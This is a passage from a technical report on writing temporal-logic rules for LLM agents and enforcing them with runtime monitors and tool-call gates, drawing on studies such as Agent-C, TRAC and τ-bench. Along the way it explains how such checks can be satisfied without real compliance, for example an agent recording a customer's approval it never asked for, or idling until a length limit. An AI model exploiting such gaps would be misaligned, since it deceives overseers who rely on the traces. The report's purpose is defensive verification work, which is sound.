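The symposium figures show that even experts make mistakes. The experts were also wrong on 21% of questions about whether a law of ordinary LTL still holds on finite traces. One such law, `¬X a = X ¬a`, fails at the last step of a finite trace. The figures do not show that experts know less than students, since the students had just had lectures on the subject, while the experts answered a random selection of the questions without any introduction to the finite semantics.

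People in every group judged a given trace far more reliably than they wrote a formula. Part of this gap exists because a guess between yes and no is right half the time, but the gap is still a good reason to review a rule using example runs.

### Patterns compared with formulas

In 1999 Dwyer and colleagues could not yet say whether patterns help people learn a logic, write faster and make fewer errors. Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic*, ran a controlled experiment relevant to the questions about speed and errors.

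They randomly assigned 215 computer science students to one of three notations. One group used the catalogue's patterns, such as "a precedes b", and another used LTL. The third used EPL, an event-processing language in which a rule has a starting verdict and queries that change the verdict when certain events appear. The students received an introduction a week ahead and could bring notes. They had 90 minutes to formalise five tasks based on rules from lending, hospitals and construction. In one task, a bank manager has to evaluate the risk of a loan before signing the contract, which is similar to verifying identity before changing an account.

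Three experts graded every answer separately for syntax and for meaning. The average scores for meaning, after the exclusion of eight students, were:

| Participants | Patterns | EPL | LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 bachelor's students | 50% | 38% | 28% |
| 62 master's students | 47% | 50% | 31% |
| 59 of these students with at least a year's work in industry | 49% | 44% | 31% |

The advantage of patterns over LTL was statistically significant in all three rows. Their advantage over EPL was significant only for the bachelor's students, so a notation without the catalogue can also do well with more advanced users.

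Two earlier experiments by Czepa and Zdun, with 216 participants in total, tested how well people read rules. Participants saw a rule and a trace and decided whether a proposed verdict was right. According to Czepa and colleagues, people understood the patterns best, then EPL, then LTL.

The answer to the 1999 question is therefore yes for correctness, at least for students who would otherwise write LTL. The writing experiment found no significant difference in speed. The bachelor's students averaged 49 minutes with patterns and 43 with LTL. The question about learning remains open because nobody in the experiment used patterns to learn LTL.

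The gain is large, but a score of about 50% is still poor. With a pattern, users don't have to write nested operators, so they avoid mistakes such as a missing inner G. They still have to pick the right pattern, put the events in the right places and notice everything the sentence requires. PROPEL's options address some of these difficulties, but Smith and colleagues report only that they were satisfied with several properties they had tried, and they wrote that a careful evaluation was still to come.

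Research on templates for requirements in general has a similar gap. *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (Darif, El Boussaidi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 133 studies of restricted forms of English, including fill-in templates. Most of the approaches' inventors offered no validation or only a worked example. The exceptions are encouraging. In one study with 107 participants, a catalogue of templates led to clearer and more complete requirements without taking more time. However, those templates were for non-functional requirements, such as performance or security, and the temporal formula for a clear and complete requirement can still be wrong.

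### Translation by language models

A language model can write the first draft of a formal rule. Kamath and colleagues tested this with Agent-C, their system for checking tool calls against formal rules. Its rule language resembles the catalogue. Predicates such as `before` and `after` take tool calls and conditions, so people can write rules without nesting U and W.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a set of rules from the English policy. Its rules differed from the hand-written ones and tended to contain unnecessary checks. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then acted as a retail agent under each set of rules. With both sets, every run followed the policy, and 42.11% of the tasks also ended in success.

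This is a good result for the method, but it doesn't show that the two sets of rules are equivalent. Different rules can give equal scores if no test run reaches a situation where the difference matters. For example, an unnecessary check matters only when a customer's request fails it. The comparison used one agent model and only the retail tasks with benign users, not those in which a user tries to get round the policy. Kamath and colleagues also didn't test Claude writing free-form LTL formulas, so the experiment doesn't show whether the fixed predicates helped.

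One possible safeguard is to have a model translate the formal rule back into English, so that the policy's owner can compare the result with the original. Garanina, Zyubin and Anureev (2025), in *Developing controlled natural language for formal specification patterns using AI assistants*, also went from formal patterns to English. They started with one general pattern with six blanks, set some of the blanks to always true or always false, and had Google's AI assistant simplify the English sentence to match.

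In one case the simplified formula was `G(trigger → reaction)`. Without seeing it, the assistant wrote a sentence with a time limit that the formula does not contain. With the formula in the prompt, it wrote "After 'trigger', 'reaction' must occur." This is better but still imprecise, because the formula requires the reaction at the same step as the trigger. Most people would take the sentence to allow a later reaction, which is the response pattern `G(trigger → F reaction)`. A reviewer who reads only the English paraphrase can therefore miss this difference.

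### Reviewing a drafted rule

Example runs expose such differences better. The policy's owner sorts a handful of short runs into acceptable and unacceptable, preferably before seeing any formula, and a program compares these decisions with the formula's verdicts. The runs that answered PROPEL's questions can serve again as tests. Here are three drafts of the identity rule on four runs:

| Run | Owner's decision | `G(verify → F change)` | `¬change W verify` | Alternate precedence |
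|---|---|---|---|---|
| `verify, finish` | accept | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| `change, finish` | reject | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| `verify, change, change` | reject | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| `verify, change, verify, change` | accept | accepts | accepts | accepts |

Only alternate precedence matches the owner's judgment in every row. All three drafts give the same result in the bottom row, but that row would expose a draft that allowed only one change per run.

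The most useful tests are pairs of runs that differ by one event, where one run is acceptable and the other is not. If the owner wants different verdicts on two runs with the same trace, such as `yes, yes, pay, pay`, the trace has to record more information. To cross-check a new pattern further, Czepa and colleagues suggest also writing the rule in EPL and using that version to test the LTL formula.

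The tests also need a check for vacuous satisfaction. For a rule of the form `G(condition → requirement)`, the check replaces the requirement with `false`. The identity rule becomes `G(change → false)`, which means that no change ever happens. The run `verify, finish` satisfies this altered rule, so it does not test the original requirement. The run `verify, change` does test it, because it violates the altered rule and satisfies the original. Every rule needs at least one accepted run of this kind.

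A wrong event name can cause the same problem. If the tool appears in the trace as `update_account`, a rule about `change` accepts every run, including those in which the agent did not verify anyone. Searching some recorded runs for each event in the rule will usually reveal the wrong name.

### Rules that cannot all be kept

A rule can pass these tests and still clash with another rule. Suppose the shop's privacy team wants no order data read before the identity check. The security team has designed a check that asks the customer about their latest order, so the agent has to read the order first:

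```
¬read_order W verify     privacy: verify before reading an order
¬verify W read_order     security: read an order before verifying
```

Each rule is sensible alone, but together they forbid both `read_order` and `verify`, because whichever came first would break one of the rules. The identity rule requires a `verify` before every `change`, so the agent can never change an account either. A gate that enforced all three rules would block every call to `read_order`, `verify` and `change`.

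A program that only checks whether some run satisfies all the rules would miss this conflict, because `login, finish` satisfies them vacuously. A better test also requires the run to contain a `change`. In LTL, this means joining the rules with `∧ F change` and checking whether any finite trace satisfies the result. Smith and colleagues mention this general kind of consistency check as one use for the automata that PROPEL produces.

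A reviewer doesn't need such a tool for a small set of rules. One handwritten run that completes an ordinary task and satisfies every rule proves that the rules are compatible for that task. No such run exists here, so the shop has to change a rule or a tool. It could add a tool that presents the security question to the customer without showing the agent the order.

Other conflicts arise only after certain events. Take the rule that the agent shows the order after every payment, `G(pay → F show)`, and a strict stop rule that forbids all tool calls from `stop` until `resume`. An ordinary run such as `show, yes, pay, show, finish` satisfies both. But if the user says stop directly after the payment, the agent owes a `show` that it may not carry out, and only the user can end the ban:

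`show, yes, pay, stop`

A reviewer can find conflicts between rules by inserting each message the user might send at each point of an ordinary run, then checking whether the agent could still keep every rule if the user said nothing more. Someone also has to decide which rule takes priority. If stopping matters more, the response rule should accept `stop` as an alternative to `show`, as in `G(pay → F(show ∨ stop))`. If the customer must always see what they paid for, the stop rule should allow `show`.

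## Checking patterns while an agent runs

A reviewer can test a rule on complete runs, but a gate has to allow or block each tool call before the rest of the run is known. At that point the agent may have neither kept nor broken the rule.

### Three verdicts

In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart introduced a third truth value for unfinished runs. Based on the events so far, a monitor that uses this scheme returns "satisfied" if the rule will hold however the run continues, "violated" if it will fail however the run continues, and "undecided" if both outcomes are still possible.

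The plain confirmation rule, `¬pay W yes`, can produce all three verdicts. After `login, show` it is undecided, because the next event could be a `yes` or a payment. After `login, yes` it is satisfied for the rest of the run. After `login, pay` it is violated, since a later `yes` can't undo the payment. If the run ends while a rule is still undecided, the monitor evaluates the formula on the finished trace, which gives true or false.

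### Progression through a precedence rule

Progression is a simple way to compute these verdicts. After each event, the monitor rewrites the rule into whatever the rest of the run still has to satisfy. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, use it in TRAC, a family of algorithms for monitoring language models. The rewriting splits each operator into a part about the current step and a part about the future:

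```
p        becomes  true if p holds at this step, otherwise false
X p      becomes  p
G p      becomes  [p] ∧ G p
F p      becomes  [p] ∨ F p
p U q    becomes  [q] ∨ ([p] ∧ (p U q))
p W q    becomes  [q] ∨ ([p] ∧ (p W q))
```

Here `[p]` stands for the result of rewriting p with the current event. U and W follow the same scheme because they differ only when the run ends before q happens. Here is the confirmation rule on the run `login, show, yes, pay`:

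| Event | Rewritten rule | Simplified | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `login` | `false ∨ (true ∧ (¬pay W yes))` | `¬pay W yes` | undecided |
| `show` | `false ∨ (true ∧ (¬pay W yes))` | `¬pay W yes` | undecided |
| `yes` | `true ∨ (true ∧ (¬pay W yes))` | `true` | satisfied |
| `pay` | `true` | `true` | satisfied |

If the agent pays straight after `show`, the rule becomes `false ∨ (false ∧ (¬pay W yes))`, which simplifies to `false`. A gate tests this rewriting on a proposed call before the call runs. If the result is `false`, the gate blocks the call and keeps the old formula, because the payment never happened.

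Alternate precedence, which requires a new `yes` for every payment, has two parts, `¬pay W yes` and `G(pay → X_w(¬pay W yes))`. A `yes` removes the first part, and the next payment brings it back. The monitor therefore switches between two formulas and needs to store only the current one. This rule never reaches "satisfied" during a run, because the agent could always make a later payment without a new `yes`.

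Rewriting alone can miss a violation that is already certain. For example, the privacy and security rules together block every identity check. If another rule requires the agent to change the account at some point after such a check, no run can satisfy all the rules. Yet after `login`, every formula is unchanged and the monitor reports "undecided". Alamdari and colleagues accept this limitation, citing an earlier argument that such cases are rare in real specifications.

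Winkler and colleagues close this gap by testing after each step whether any continuation could satisfy the remaining formula, which takes time. They compared this method with the usual one, which builds an automaton from the formula in advance, on 3,637 pairs, each consisting of a trace and a large set of DECLARE constraints extracted from business records. Within three minutes per pair, progression with this test finished 3,535 pairs and the automaton method finished 2,621. On pairs that both finished, the automaton method was typically about twice as fast. Both methods would easily handle the few short rules in this report's running example, but checking could take too long for a company that joins hundreds of policy rules into one formula.

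Monitoring each rule separately keeps the formulas small, shows which rule was broken, and lets a developer add or remove rules during a run. However, separate monitors can't detect conflicts between rules.

### What a gate can refuse

A rule is a safety property if every violation becomes certain at some finite point in the run. The confirmation rule is a safety property because an unauthorised payment violates it whatever the agent does next. A rule is a liveness property if every unfinished run can still be continued so that it satisfies the rule. The existence rule `F log` is a liveness property because the agent could always write its note later.

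*Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, also defines co-safety properties, for which every satisfaction is definite at some finite point. These include `F log`, which stays satisfied once the agent has logged a note. The response rule `G(pay → F show)` can be neither definitely violated nor definitely satisfied while a run continues, because the agent may still show the order after a payment and may still make another payment.

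A quick test for safety is to move every "not" inward until it stands directly before an event. If the only temporal operators left are G, W and weak next, the formula is a safety property. This follows from a criterion that Winkler and colleagues give. For example, the at-most-once rule `¬F(refund ∧ X F refund)` becomes `G(refund → X_w G ¬refund)`, which passes. A formula that fails the test may still be a safety property.

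Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* shows that a mechanism that can only watch a run and stop it can enforce only safety properties. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes actions the mechanism can control from those it can only observe. This matters for agents because a gate controls tool calls but only observes user messages. It can therefore enforce a rule by refusing calls only if every violation becomes definite at a tool call.

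That gives the following sorting, where R is the event that closes the scope:

| Pattern | Global or after | After-until | Before or between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence, at most k, precedence | Gate refuses the forbidden call | Gate refuses the forbidden call | Gate can refuse only R, after the forbidden call has run |
| Existence, at least k, response | Gate has nothing to refuse before the run ends | Gate refuses R until the agent has acted, but R may never come | Gate refuses R until the agent has acted |

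The chain patterns behave like the simpler patterns they extend, except for the precedence chain with two effects, where a violation is certain only once the second effect occurs. Whether a gate can enforce universality depends on what can change the state. A gate can keep the session under the user's own account if only tool calls can switch accounts, but it can't stop a session from expiring.

The before scope gives the oddest behaviour. If "the agent deletes nothing before it logs in" is written with this scope, a deletion at the start leaves the requirement undecided, because the agent might never log in. The gate therefore lets the agent delete the mail and then blocks `login`, because logging in would now violate the requirement. If the requirement is written as precedence, `¬delete W login`, the gate blocks the deletion.

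Precedence with the after scope needs the corrected formula from the confirmation section. Under the catalogue's formula, the run `show, pay` stays undecided because a later `show` could still satisfy the formula, so the gate would allow the payment.

### A between rule at the gate

The stop rule with the between scope fails in a similar way. After `stop, delete`, the rule is undecided, since it applies only if a `resume` comes. A gate that refuses only definite violations lets the deletion through. An equivalent formula makes the consequence visible:

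```
G(stop → ((delete → G ¬resume) W resume))
```

From `stop` until the next `resume`, any deletion bans `resume`. The formula contains only G and W, so the between rule is a safety property, although its original form with F and U doesn't pass the quick test. The rule is still useless at the gate because the event that completes the violation is the user's own message, which the gate can't block. Hiding the message from the agent would keep the violation out of the trace, but the mail would still be gone and the agent would stay idle against the user's wishes.

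A more cautious gate could block any call that a later user message might turn into a violation. It would then block every deletion between `stop` and `resume`, as the after-until rule requires. Writing the after-until rule directly is simpler, and a log checker using the same formula will give the same results as the gate.

### A duty that ends at `finish`

A gate can't make an agent show the order after a payment. It can, however, refuse to let the agent close the run without doing so:

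```
G(pay → (¬finish W show))
```

This is a safety property that can be violated only at a tool call. In the sequence `yes, pay, finish`, the gate blocks `finish` and can report what is missing to the agent. Similarly, `G(open_a → (¬finish W close_a))` keeps the agent from finishing while file a is open.

The agent may still never show the order. It could call other tools until a length limit ends the run, and that run would satisfy the formula. The shop therefore also needs the plain response rule to find these runs in the logs.

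A gate can also keep the response rule as it is and check it only when the agent tries to finish. This requires a finer verdict than "undecided". Winkler and colleagues call a rule "currently satisfied" or "currently violated", depending on whether it would hold if the run ended now. After `pay`, the response rule is currently violated, so the gate blocks `finish` until the next `show` makes the rule currently satisfied.

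Many agents end a run by writing an answer instead of calling a tool. When the model writes text without a tool call, Agent-C (Kamath and colleagues) checks whether the run may end there and labels the ending safe or erroneous. Agent-C doesn't stop a run from ending with a duty unfulfilled, and its proof of compliance covers only runs with a safe ending.

Like the plain response rule, this rule must allow for a `stop` right after the payment, so `show ∨ stop` replaces `show`. Otherwise, an agent whose stop rule forbids `show` could not finish here either.

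### Refusals in twelve workflows

Elkoussy and Perez measured how refusals affect agents' behaviour. They wrote twelve workflow templates, such as repeating a calculation until a total reaches a target, or processing each item of a list according to whether it is odd or even. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names like `tool_a`, so agents can't infer the right order from the names. Correct runs took between 2 and 50 calls.

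Seven models, with 26 billion to a trillion parameters, each made 360 runs in each of three settings. In the baseline, nothing interfered with the run, and software scored the trace afterwards. Under "block-and-warn", a gate blocked calls that violated a rule and warned the agent, but let a call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. Under "soft-block", the gate also ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

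The compliance score is the weighted share of rules the agent followed. Rules about order and the number of calls carry almost three quarters of the weight.

| Model | Passed full-order check, baseline | Compliance, baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 11.1% | 61.7% | 71.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 29.2% | 78.9% | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 68.6% | 87.4% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
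| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.9% | 59.6% | 86.7% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.2% | 90.9% | 89.6% | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.3% | 73.5% | 82.3% | 73.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45.0% | 83.1% | 89.1% | 72.4% |

Of the six kinds of rule, every model did worst on full order. That check is strict, since one missing call out of 50 fails it. But the models also passed only 14% to 81% of the checks on the order of pairs of calls, compared with 86% to 98% of the checks on how often they called each tool, so they mostly made the right calls in the wrong order. Elkoussy and Perez attribute many of these failures to models issuing calls in one batch when each call should have waited for the previous one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro still gave the correct answer in 94% of its runs, so checking only the answers would have missed the problem.

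Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models and lowered it for the two with the highest baselines. Soft-block, which ends the run, scored below block-and-warn for six models and below the baseline for three. An agent whose run has ended can't correct the order of its calls or make the required calls it hasn't made yet.

No model complied fully, even under block-and-warn. The exception for repeated calls probably explains little of this, because agents rarely repeated a blocked call. Many of the rules require the agent to make a call, and blocking other calls can't make it do so. Elkoussy and Perez's software checks these rules only after the run ends.

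They also used the score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Its compliance on the twelve workflows rose from 56% to 78%, and its share of correct answers from 13% to 57%. The gains can't be credited to the rules alone, because half of the reward came from correct answers and similarity to a model solution.

### Agent-C and the 100% figure

Agent-C tries to replace a forbidden call with an allowed one. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and checks whether any continuation would keep the rules. It does this with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true. If the solver finds no such continuation, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With an open-weight model, it can resume generation from the point where the model chose the tool, but with a closed model it has to resend the whole prompt. After a set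 number of failed attempts, it records an error message that the model receives on its next turn.

Kamath and colleagues tested it on τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and on 34 adversarial tasks they wrote themselves, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as the details of somebody else's order. "Conformance" is the share of runs that kept the policy. Without Agent-C, two leading models of 2025 scored as follows:

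| Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, ordinary (115) | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Airline, ordinary (50) | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Retail, adversarial (17) | 23.5% | 70.6% |
| Airline, adversarial (17) | 47.1% | 78.4% |
| All tasks | 77.4% | 83.7% |

With Agent-C, both models reached 100% in every row of the table. Without it, they were about equally reliable with ordinary customers, and GPT-5's better total came from the adversarial tasks. Smaller models gained more. Qwen3-8B, for example, went from 23% to 100% on the ordinary retail tasks.

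Kamath and colleagues report that success on the ordinary tasks also rose with Agent-C, from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. Part of the rise may come from their definition of success, which requires the agent to both complete the task and follow the policy. An agent that would otherwise fail by breaking a rule may, with Agent-C, find a permitted way to complete the task. Success also depends on the quality of the rules. In LeanGuard's retail test, where one limit was stricter than the shop's policy, success fell when the gate was on.

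Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows leaves the trace compliant, so the 100% figure mainly confirms that their software works as the proof describes. It doesn't measure how well the models understand the policy or how useful they are. An agent that called no tools would break no ordering rule, and both models still completed only about 43% of the airline tasks.

The figure also depends on the written rules and on what enters the trace. Agent-C enforces each rule as written, even if it misstates the policy. For rules that require the customer's approval, Kamath and colleagues gave the agents an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, which only records the approval in the trace. If a model calls it without asking the customer, the trace still satisfies the rule. The experiment therefore establishes only that the agents' recorded traces satisfied the written rules.

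The checks cost some time. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C and 333 without it.

### Model-made labels and model judges

Labels are the weak point of any monitor that has to interpret language, and Alamdari and colleagues' proof that TRAC's "violated" and "satisfied" verdicts are correct assumes perfect labels. It matters in practice whether a monitor with imperfect labels still does better than the obvious alternative of giving a language model the whole log and asking it which rules the agent broke.

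The tests used logs from three simulated environments: a puzzle about delivering packages by truck, a cooking game and a set of school science experiments. Most of the 27 rules for the truck puzzle use patterns from the catalogue, such as delivering package 2 before package 1 (precedence) and loading package 5 at most once (bounded existence). The models ranged from Qwen 2.5 7B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. As judges, they were given the log and the rules in English, with or without worked examples. As labelers, they only marked which propositions were true at each step, and TRAC used those labels to check the rules.

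Over 40 runs, TRAC with model-made labels detected violations more reliably than the judges in all three environments, and TRAC with small labelers matched or beat the largest judges. Giving the judges perfect labels for every step didn't reliably improve their detection, so their main difficulty was tracking the order of events rather than recognising individual events.

The labels were 87% to 99% accurate in the cooking and science environments but only 77% to 79% for the trucks, where the largest models did hardly better than the smallest. An error rate of one in five is too high for a gate on payments. A wrong label can also have lasting effects, because one false `yes` satisfies plain precedence for the rest of the run.

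The comparison favours the monitor in one respect, because Alamdari and colleagues took the correct verdicts from TRAC itself, run on perfect labels. A judge that read an ambiguous English rule differently was therefore marked wrong. But ambiguity can't fully explain the judges' errors. In a separate test, the researchers gave models the rules in everyday English, in precise English, and in precise English with the LTL formula, and no version reliably improved accuracy.

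That test is one of several experiments on artificial traces, in which each step describes a random animal, shape, colour and number. Labelling these steps is trivial, so errors must come from reasoning about time. Half of the traces satisfied the rule, so guessing would score 50%.

- **Distance.** The simple rule was that one event must happen and another must follow later. Alamdari and colleagues placed the two events 1 to 1,000 steps apart. Smaller models began to slip at a gap of about 10 steps and ended up close to guessing. The strongest models coped with the simple rule but declined on a complex one with 16 alternative sequences.
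- **Number of rules.** With 1 to 20 rules to check at once, smaller models lost accuracy on simple rules as the list grew. The strongest models did so on complex rules.

The models named in the paper date from 2025 or earlier and had no tools, so current models probably stay accurate for longer. A progression monitor has no such limit, because the formula `¬pay W yes` does not change even after a thousand harmless events.

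Once a violation makes the formula `false`, it stays `false`, so a monitor for logs can't count further violations unless it resets the formula. TRAC has a variant that restarts from the original rule, but with the stop rule this can miss violations. In `stop, delete, delete`, the monitor reports the first deletion but accepts the second, because restarting discards the earlier `stop`. The monitor catches both if it instead continues from the formula as it stood just before the violating call, as a gate does.

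### Refusals in the middle of a transaction

Refusing a call is harmless if no earlier call has changed anything. Elkoussy and Perez warn that refusing a call after an earlier one has taken effect, or stopping the run halfway through, can leave a system in an inconsistent state. Their experiments can't show how often this happens because they used arithmetic tools, which have no lasting effects.

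The exchange rule from the confirmation section is an example of this danger. It requires a `yes` before any refund that is followed by a new payment. If the agent issues the refund without asking, the rule is still undecided, so the gate allows the refund. The gate then blocks the new payment because it would violate the rule. The customer has the money back but no replacement, and a later `yes` doesn't help, because the rule requires one before the refund. The gate will block every payment for the rest of the run, including one for an unrelated purchase.

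The remedy is to decide before the first call that is hard to undo. The shop could offer one tool, `exchange`, that carries out either both parts on the server or neither, and require a `yes` before the agent calls it. If the two calls have to stay separate, the agent could first announce its plan with a call such as `start_exchange`, and the gate could require the `yes` at that point.

Predicting violations before they happen may also help. A version of TRAC has the model generate several possible continuations, three steps long in the experiments, and estimates how likely a violation is. If the risk is too high, the software can remind the agent of the rule, choose the safest of five candidate actions, or hand the step to a model instructed only to keep the rules. In every combination of model and environment that Alamdari and colleagues tried, at least one of these methods reduced violations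 without a significant loss in task performance. For the exchange, the forecast could show the coming payment while the refund is still only proposed. Because the forecast is an estimate, it can supplement a gate but can't replace one.

A user's `stop` can arrive at the same moment, after the refund and before the payment. A stop rule that forbids every call leaves the exchange half finished. The shop can exempt calls that complete or reverse a transaction under way, but then the agent keeps acting after the user has told it to stop, possibly with the user's money. It is safer to exempt only a call that moves no money, such as `handoff`, which passes the case to a person who can see what has happened and ask the customer what to do.

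## How many real agent rules fit the catalogue

In the 1999 survey, 92% of the specifications matched a pattern, but none of them concerned a language model. No published study appears to have sorted the rules of language-model agents by the same patterns. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of research on specifying and verifying agents, describes temporal logic as the dominant specification language. But its dominance doesn't show how many agent rules fit the eight patterns.

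Some agent policies are public, so it is possible to make a rough count.

### The retail policy of τ-bench

τ-bench's retail policy tells a customer-service agent how to cancel, modify, return and exchange orders. *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark for agents that talk to customers by phone, reprints the policy as part of τ³-bench, the current successor, which Barres, one of the developers, lists as released on 18 March 2026. The wording is almost the same as in *τ²-Bench* (2025).

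The classification below is an original reading of that policy, not a published result. It rests on these choices:

- A rule is anything that requires, forbids or restricts an action of the agent. Descriptions of the database, and of what happens after a call, don't count.
- If the policy gives the same rule for several actions, such as cancelling and returning, each one counts. General summaries of those rules don't.
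- One step holds a user message or a whole response from the model, with any tool calls and their results.
- Software must be able to decide each proposition from one step and the shop's database at that moment. A labeler may interpret the wording of a message.

The last column shows whether a value at one step must match a value at another. For example, the agent must check the status of the same order it later cancels.

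| Rule | Count | Pattern and scope | Matching values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticate the user at the beginning | 1 | Precedence, global | no |
| Give information only after authentication | 1 | Precedence, global | no |
| Help only one user per conversation | 1 | Absence, after authentication | yes |
| List the details and get a yes before changing the database | 1 | Chain precedence, global | yes |
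| Make up no information or procedures | 1 | None: depends on everything said and retrieved so far | – |
| Give no subjective recommendations or comments | 1 | Absence, global | no |
| Make at most one tool call at a time | 1 | Absence, global | no |
| Don't combine a tool call with a message to the user | 1 | Absence, global | no |
| Deny requests that are against the policy | 1 | None: the condition is the rest of the policy | – |
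| Transfer to a human if and only if the agent's actions can't handle the request | 1 | None: depends on what the agent could do | – |
| After the transfer call, send a fixed message | 1 | Response, global | no |
| Call the exchange or modify tools only once per order | 1 | Bounded existence, global | yes |
| Collect all items to be changed before the call | 1 | None: depends on wishes the user may not have stated | – |
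| Cancel or modify only pending orders | 2 | Absence, global | no |
| Return or exchange only delivered orders | 2 | Absence, global | no |
| Check an order's status before changing it | 4 | Precedence, global | yes |
| The user confirms the order and the reason before a cancellation | 1 | Precedence, global | yes |
| Accept only two reasons for cancelling | 1 | Absence, global | no |
| In a pending order, change only the address, payment method or item options | 1 | Absence, global | no |
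| Change to a single payment method that differs from the original | 1 | Absence, global | no |
| Use a gift card only if its balance is high enough | 3 | Absence, global | no |
| Remind the user to name all items before a modification or exchange | 2 | Precedence, global | yes |
| Replace items only with available ones of the same product | 2 | Absence, global | no |
| The user names a payment method before an item change, return or exchange | 3 | Precedence, global | yes |
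| The user confirms the order and the items before a return | 1 | Precedence, global | yes |
| Refund a return only to the original payment method or an existing gift card | 1 | Absence, global | no |

This gives the following totals:

| Pattern | Rules | Of these, with matching values |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | 17 | 1 |
| Precedence | 13 | 11 |
| Chain precedence | 1 | 1 |
| Response | 1 | 0 |
| Bounded existence | 1 | 1 |
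| None | 4 | – |
| Total | 37 | 14 |

Of the 37 rules, 33 (89%) fit a pattern. Counting each row once gives 22 of 26 (85%). Both figures are close to the 92% in the 1999 sample, but the mix of patterns is very different. Response made up 44% of the 1999 sample and appears once among the agent rules. Precedence, including its chain form, rises from 5% to 38%.

A likely reason is that the policy never states the retail agent's main duty, which is to carry out what the customer asks. Many systems in the 1999 sample had to answer requests, and their specifications required a response to each one. The retail policy only lists the kinds of help the agent can give and sets conditions on them.

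The 89% overstates how much the patterns contribute. Thirteen of the absence rules depend only on a single call, its arguments and the database, as in "cancel only pending orders". They could also be classed as universality rules, since "no cancellation of an order that isn't pending" and "every cancelled order is pending" mean the same thing. A tool can check such a rule itself, without needing a trace. The benchmark's exchange tool already does this, returning an error if the order hasn't been delivered.

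Only 17 of the matched rules depend on earlier steps, and 14 of these also require values to match between steps, such as which order is involved. A formula that uses only event names would let the agent check the status of one order and then cancel another. The other three are the two authentication rules and the rule about the message after a transfer. If a match requires the catalogue's formula to work with event names alone, the share of rules that match falls from 33 of 37 (89%) to 19 of 37 (51%).

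### Authentication and transfers

Readers could reasonably disagree about how to classify the rule "at the beginning of the conversation, you have to authenticate the user identity". The table classifies it as precedence, which means the agent may do nothing else for the customer before authentication. But "have to" also supports existence, which would require authentication even in a run where the customer leaves without giving an email address or a name.

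A banking policy in *τ-Knowledge* (2026) requires the agent to verify identity only if it needs to access or modify customer information, and one verification is enough for the whole conversation, so the rule is plain precedence. The same policy requires the agent to record each verification with a logging tool, which is a response rule. Wording can therefore determine which pattern a rule fits, and a different policy can contain patterns that are rare in this one.

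The transfer rule is harder to classify. The table gives it no pattern because "the request cannot be handled within the scope of your actions" describes what the agent could do, not what happened at one step. Somebody else might let a labeler mark such requests as `beyond`. "If and only if" then splits into two rules:

```
G(beyond → F transfer)     transfer every such request
¬transfer W beyond         transfer nothing before such a request
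```

Counting them separately raises the match to 35 of 38, or 92%, which happens to be the 1999 figure. But a labeler would have trouble with some ordinary requests. Suppose a customer wants to cancel an order whose status is "processed". The agent may cancel only pending orders, so the request violates the policy and the agent should deny it. But the agent also has no permitted action that would do what the customer wants, so it should transfer the request. Two careful labelers could label this request differently, and the formulas would then give different verdicts on the same run.

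### Broken rules in a successful run

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that prompts language models to extract rules from an agent's own instructions and to judge whether a trace follows them. The paper's worked example is an airline run from τ²-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the agent. A customer with seven reservations suspects that she has booked some flights by mistake. The agent finds the conflicts and cancels two reservations. The database ends in the correct state, so the run receives the full benchmark score of 1.0.

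From the instructions for this run, AgentPex extracted 68 output rules, about how the agent responds, and 36 transition rules, about the order and combination of its actions. It gave the run 85 out of 100 and reported three kinds of problem:

- four subjective or overly polite remarks
- four messages that combined text for the user with a tool call
- no check of the reservations after the cancellations

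The combined messages broke an explicit rule of the airline policy, the same absence rule as in the retail policy. A run can therefore get a perfect outcome score and still violate procedure. The missing check is weaker evidence of this, because the airline policy doesn't require one. AgentPex marked the run down for departing from the plan it had predicted for the task, which included fetching the reservations again.

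The 36 transition rules are about a third of the total, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how many rules concern order, because the split between output and transition rules doesn't match the split between rules with and without a temporal pattern. Sharma and colleagues list mandatory user confirmation under output rules, although it has to come before the action, and "one tool call at a time" under transition rules, although it concerns a single response. A separate model call produces each list, so one sentence can contribute to both. The model also found 104 rules in instructions where a person might count far fewer, so any percentage depends heavily on how one divides the text.

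### Instructions in 64 software projects

Coding agents provide a larger sample. Many software projects include a file of instructions for them, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. For *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 84 such files from 64 popular projects as they stood on 23 May 2026. Language models extracted and labelled 2,116 statements, and people checked a sample of 100. Of the statements, 1,361 (64%) were policies, meaning they required, forbade or set a condition on something the agent does, and the rest were descriptions.

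The researchers sorted the policies by what a program would have to examine to enforce them:

| What enforcement has to examine | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, communication or style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
| The contents of files | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| A single command, file access or connection | 29% | "Never push to main directly." |
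| Several events, in order or linked by data | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

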